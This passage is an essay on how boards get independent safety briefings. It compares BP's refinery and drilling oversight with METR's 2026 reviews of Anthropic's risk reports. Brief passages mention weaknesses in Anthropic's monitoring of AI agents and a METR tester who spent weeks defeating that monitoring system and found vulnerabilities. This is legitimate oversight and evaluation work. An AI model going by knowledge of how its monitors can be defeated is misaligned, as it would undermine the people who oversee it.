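He could not have warned the board about the well itself. Workers misread a pressure test hours before the explosion, which an annual report on refineries would not have covered. But the lesson about injury rates did apply to drilling. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

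The committee that heard from Wilson oversaw safety across the whole company, so its members could have asked whether BP also judged its wells by injury rates, and who, outside management, was checking the wells. They may well have done so. BP had also begun to introduce a single system for running operations across its businesses, which could have persuaded them that the lessons of Texas City were already reaching the rest of the company.

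How much should a report on refineries change a director's view of drilling? Suppose directors initially think each division has a 20% chance of a serious weakness. Half of that comes from a 10% chance of a problem at head office that would weaken both divisions. The rest comes from local problems, which arise independently in each division. An expert examines only the refineries, has an 80% chance of finding a weakness there if one exists, and never raises a false alarm.

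| What the expert reports about refineries | Chance refining has a serious weakness | Chance drilling has one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| No serious weakness | 5% | 13% |
| A serious weakness | 100% | 56% |

Bad news about refineries nearly triples the estimate for drilling, while good news lowers it by only a third. In January 2007 the Baker panel reported bad news about all five refineries. In March the CSB also blamed the explosion on failings at every level of the company, which made a shared cause more likely. On these assumptions, BP's directors learned more about drilling from the panel's report than they could have from any number of reassuring reports on refineries afterward.

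BP's early reforms seem to have concentrated on refining, the business where the accident had happened. According to Claims Journal (2007), the company created a board to oversee its American operations and a system for keeping its main board better informed about refinery safety. This was a reasonable place to start, but while directors gained an independent source of information about refining, they still depended on management for information about drilling.

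In 2012 BP's board appointed a separate expert, Carl Sandlin, to report on the company's progress with 26 drilling recommendations. These came from an internal investigation led by BP's head of safety, Mark Bly, so Sandlin was checking progress against a list that management had written, whereas Wilson's list came from outsiders. Both experts started about two years after the accidents that prompted their appointments.

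A briefing can help with a risk outside its scope only if directors apply its lessons themselves. A board could make that easier by letting its expert spend part of each year on a hazard outside the agreed scope. It could also ask for a list of the company's most dangerous activities that no outsider has examined; at BP in 2009, deepwater drilling might have been near the top.

### What makes a briefing independent

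An expert chosen by the chief executive has a reason to please them. Management can also hire a respected firm mainly for its name. A judge found that Silicon Valley Bank's officers had done this with advisers such as BlackRock. It is better for a committee of non-executive directors to select the expert, agree the fee and decide whether to renew the contract.

In the United States, Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already gives the audit committee of a listed company authority to hire independent lawyers and "other advisers" it considers necessary for its duties. The company must pay them the amount the committee decides is appropriate, so a chief executive cannot block an appointment by refusing to fund it.

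This power is tied to the audit committee's duties, which mostly concern accounts and auditors. At Boeing, the audit committee's charter also covered risk oversight, so before the 737 MAX crashes it could arguably have hired an engineer to explain the flight-control software. Section 301 doesn't give the same power to a separate safety committee or to the board of a private company. A board can write it into a safety committee's charter, and should do so before a crisis, when executives have less reason to object.

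Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert, but only on matters they reasonably believe are within the expert's competence. A director of a Delaware company who relied on a refinery expert's report for questions about drilling would probably not be protected.

The expert also needs evidence that management has not summarised. An engineer can find gaps in a safety report's reasoning by reading it, but needs test records, maintenance logs and conversations with staff to check its facts. The expert has to choose the sample. If three of 400 test runs failed and managers pick which 20 to show, they can leave out all three failures.

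As with a risk officer's report, managers should be able to correct facts in a draft and add a reply, but not change its conclusions. They may need to keep trade secrets out of a published version, but directors should receive the full text.

Finally, directors need to meet privately with the person who did the work. An expert may write that a company's controls are "adequate with some reservations" but say in conversation that one reservation worries her more than everything else in the report.

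### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In May 2026 it assessed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing response as a negative response.

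METR added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. A director who received only the report would have had a correct conclusion with weak support, and could not have known that better support existed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered automated research and misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR reviewed the two sections under different terms, publishing its review of the misalignment section in October and of the automated research section in November.

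Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. It suggested minor changes, and the reviewers did not alter their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

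On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company wrote that evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. One aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

For its November work, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask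 to try those models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

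METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a disagreement with Anthropic that mattered for governance.

Anthropic had written a public and a private version of the August report, and they left different impressions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one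 leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence accurately described the central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was, the details most likely to prompt a question from a director.

### What the public and the directors received

In November, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on the removed evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

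It is unclear whether Anthropic's directors received the complete November assessment or the private version of the August report. Anthropic presents its work with evaluators as a way to be accountable to the public. Bot Mutiny's account of the assessment describes interviews with staff but no meeting with the board. The directors may have seen both documents, since Anthropic's 2025 safety policy required executives to share outside feedback with the board when deciding whether a new model's safeguards were adequate. But that requirement does not establish that the directors read these two documents.

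| Question | BP's refinery expert, from 2007 | METR, October 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the expert? | BP, on the Baker panel's advice to appoint one | Anthropic | Anthropic, which paid METR nothing |
| What evidence could the expert use? | Visits to the refineries | The internal risk report | The private report, internal data and interviews |
| Who could change the published text? | The board committee published a report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | Anthropic removed much of the evidence |
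| Did the expert report to directors? | Yes, to a committee chair | Unclear | Unclear |

METR had much better evidence in November than in October, but the public saw less of it. That trade-off would benefit a board if its directors received the unredacted text. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that competitors might use the information. That reason doesn't apply to its own directors, who have a duty to protect the company's secrets.

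If directors read only the published November assessment, they were in much the same position as the public and had to take METR's judgement largely on trust. The assessment would still have been useful to them, because it disclosed a disagreement with management about the early warning threshold. But they could not have examined the underlying evidence or used it to ask management specific questions.

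### Depending on management for access

Outside experts also get most of their information from the company, so they can face the same information gap as the board. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

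Events during the autumn assessment support part of this criticism. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

These are good reasons for the board, not management, to control the expert's access. Directors can instruct the chief executive to answer a request, which an evaluator cannot do. They can also ask for a list of every request the company refused, delayed or narrowed, with the company's explanation for each. A single refusal may have an innocent cause, but a director who learns that the company stopped a check on safety spending can at least ask for the figures herself.

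Experts who test systems directly can depend less on what management tells them. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes a staff member who spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic still had to grant access, but the tester could then find weaknesses that nobody at the company knew about and that therefore would not have come up in a report or interview.

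### Secrets and repeat work

Every outsider who sees confidential information is another possible source of a leak. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, Brinsa reports. If he is right, a leak could also make AI development more dangerous, and evaluators who care about safety should take that risk seriously.

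In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, someone stole a key to its account for using public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

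Companies can reduce the risk without keeping experts out. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A company can also have experts examine the most sensitive records on its own computers and brief directors in person. These measures don't remove the risk, but a board can weigh it against the drawbacks of having no second opinion.

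An expert who hopes for another contract may soften a report as much as an employee would. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it did not need Anthropic's money. But an evaluator whose reputation depends on access to leading companies may value that access more than a fee. Individual evaluators may also want to work for the company they evaluate. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

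BP's minimum term of five years gave the expert some protection, because someone who expects to stay for several years has less to fear from one harsh report. A fixed, non-renewable term would protect the expert better, particularly if only the non-executive directors could end it early. The board would lose someone who had learned how the company works, but it could appoint the successor a few months before the first expert leaves so that the two can work together.

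### Directors who cannot judge the answer

Directors may receive an excellent briefing and not understand it. Nathan Labenz took his worries about GPT-4 to an OpenAI director who had never used the model. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the CSB recommended that BP appoint a director with expertise in process safety. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2016) records that BP added several directors with relevant experience and had an independent refinery expert advise the safety committee. The agency accepted this as an alternative.

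A specialist on the board can recognise a weak answer and explain to the other directors why it is weak. But one specialist will not understand every hazard at a large company, and colleagues may defer to her even on subjects she knows little about. An outside expert can fill some of the gaps if directors are willing to ask basic questions.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance about twice as fast on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, but was uncertain how far the gains extended to other work. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A director who confused the two figures could badly overestimate how quickly the next model would arrive.

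She would not need to understand the statistics to have a useful conversation with METR. She could ask what evidence would move its estimate toward 1.3 or toward 3, when the company would have that evidence, and what management had agreed to do if the figure turned out to be 3.
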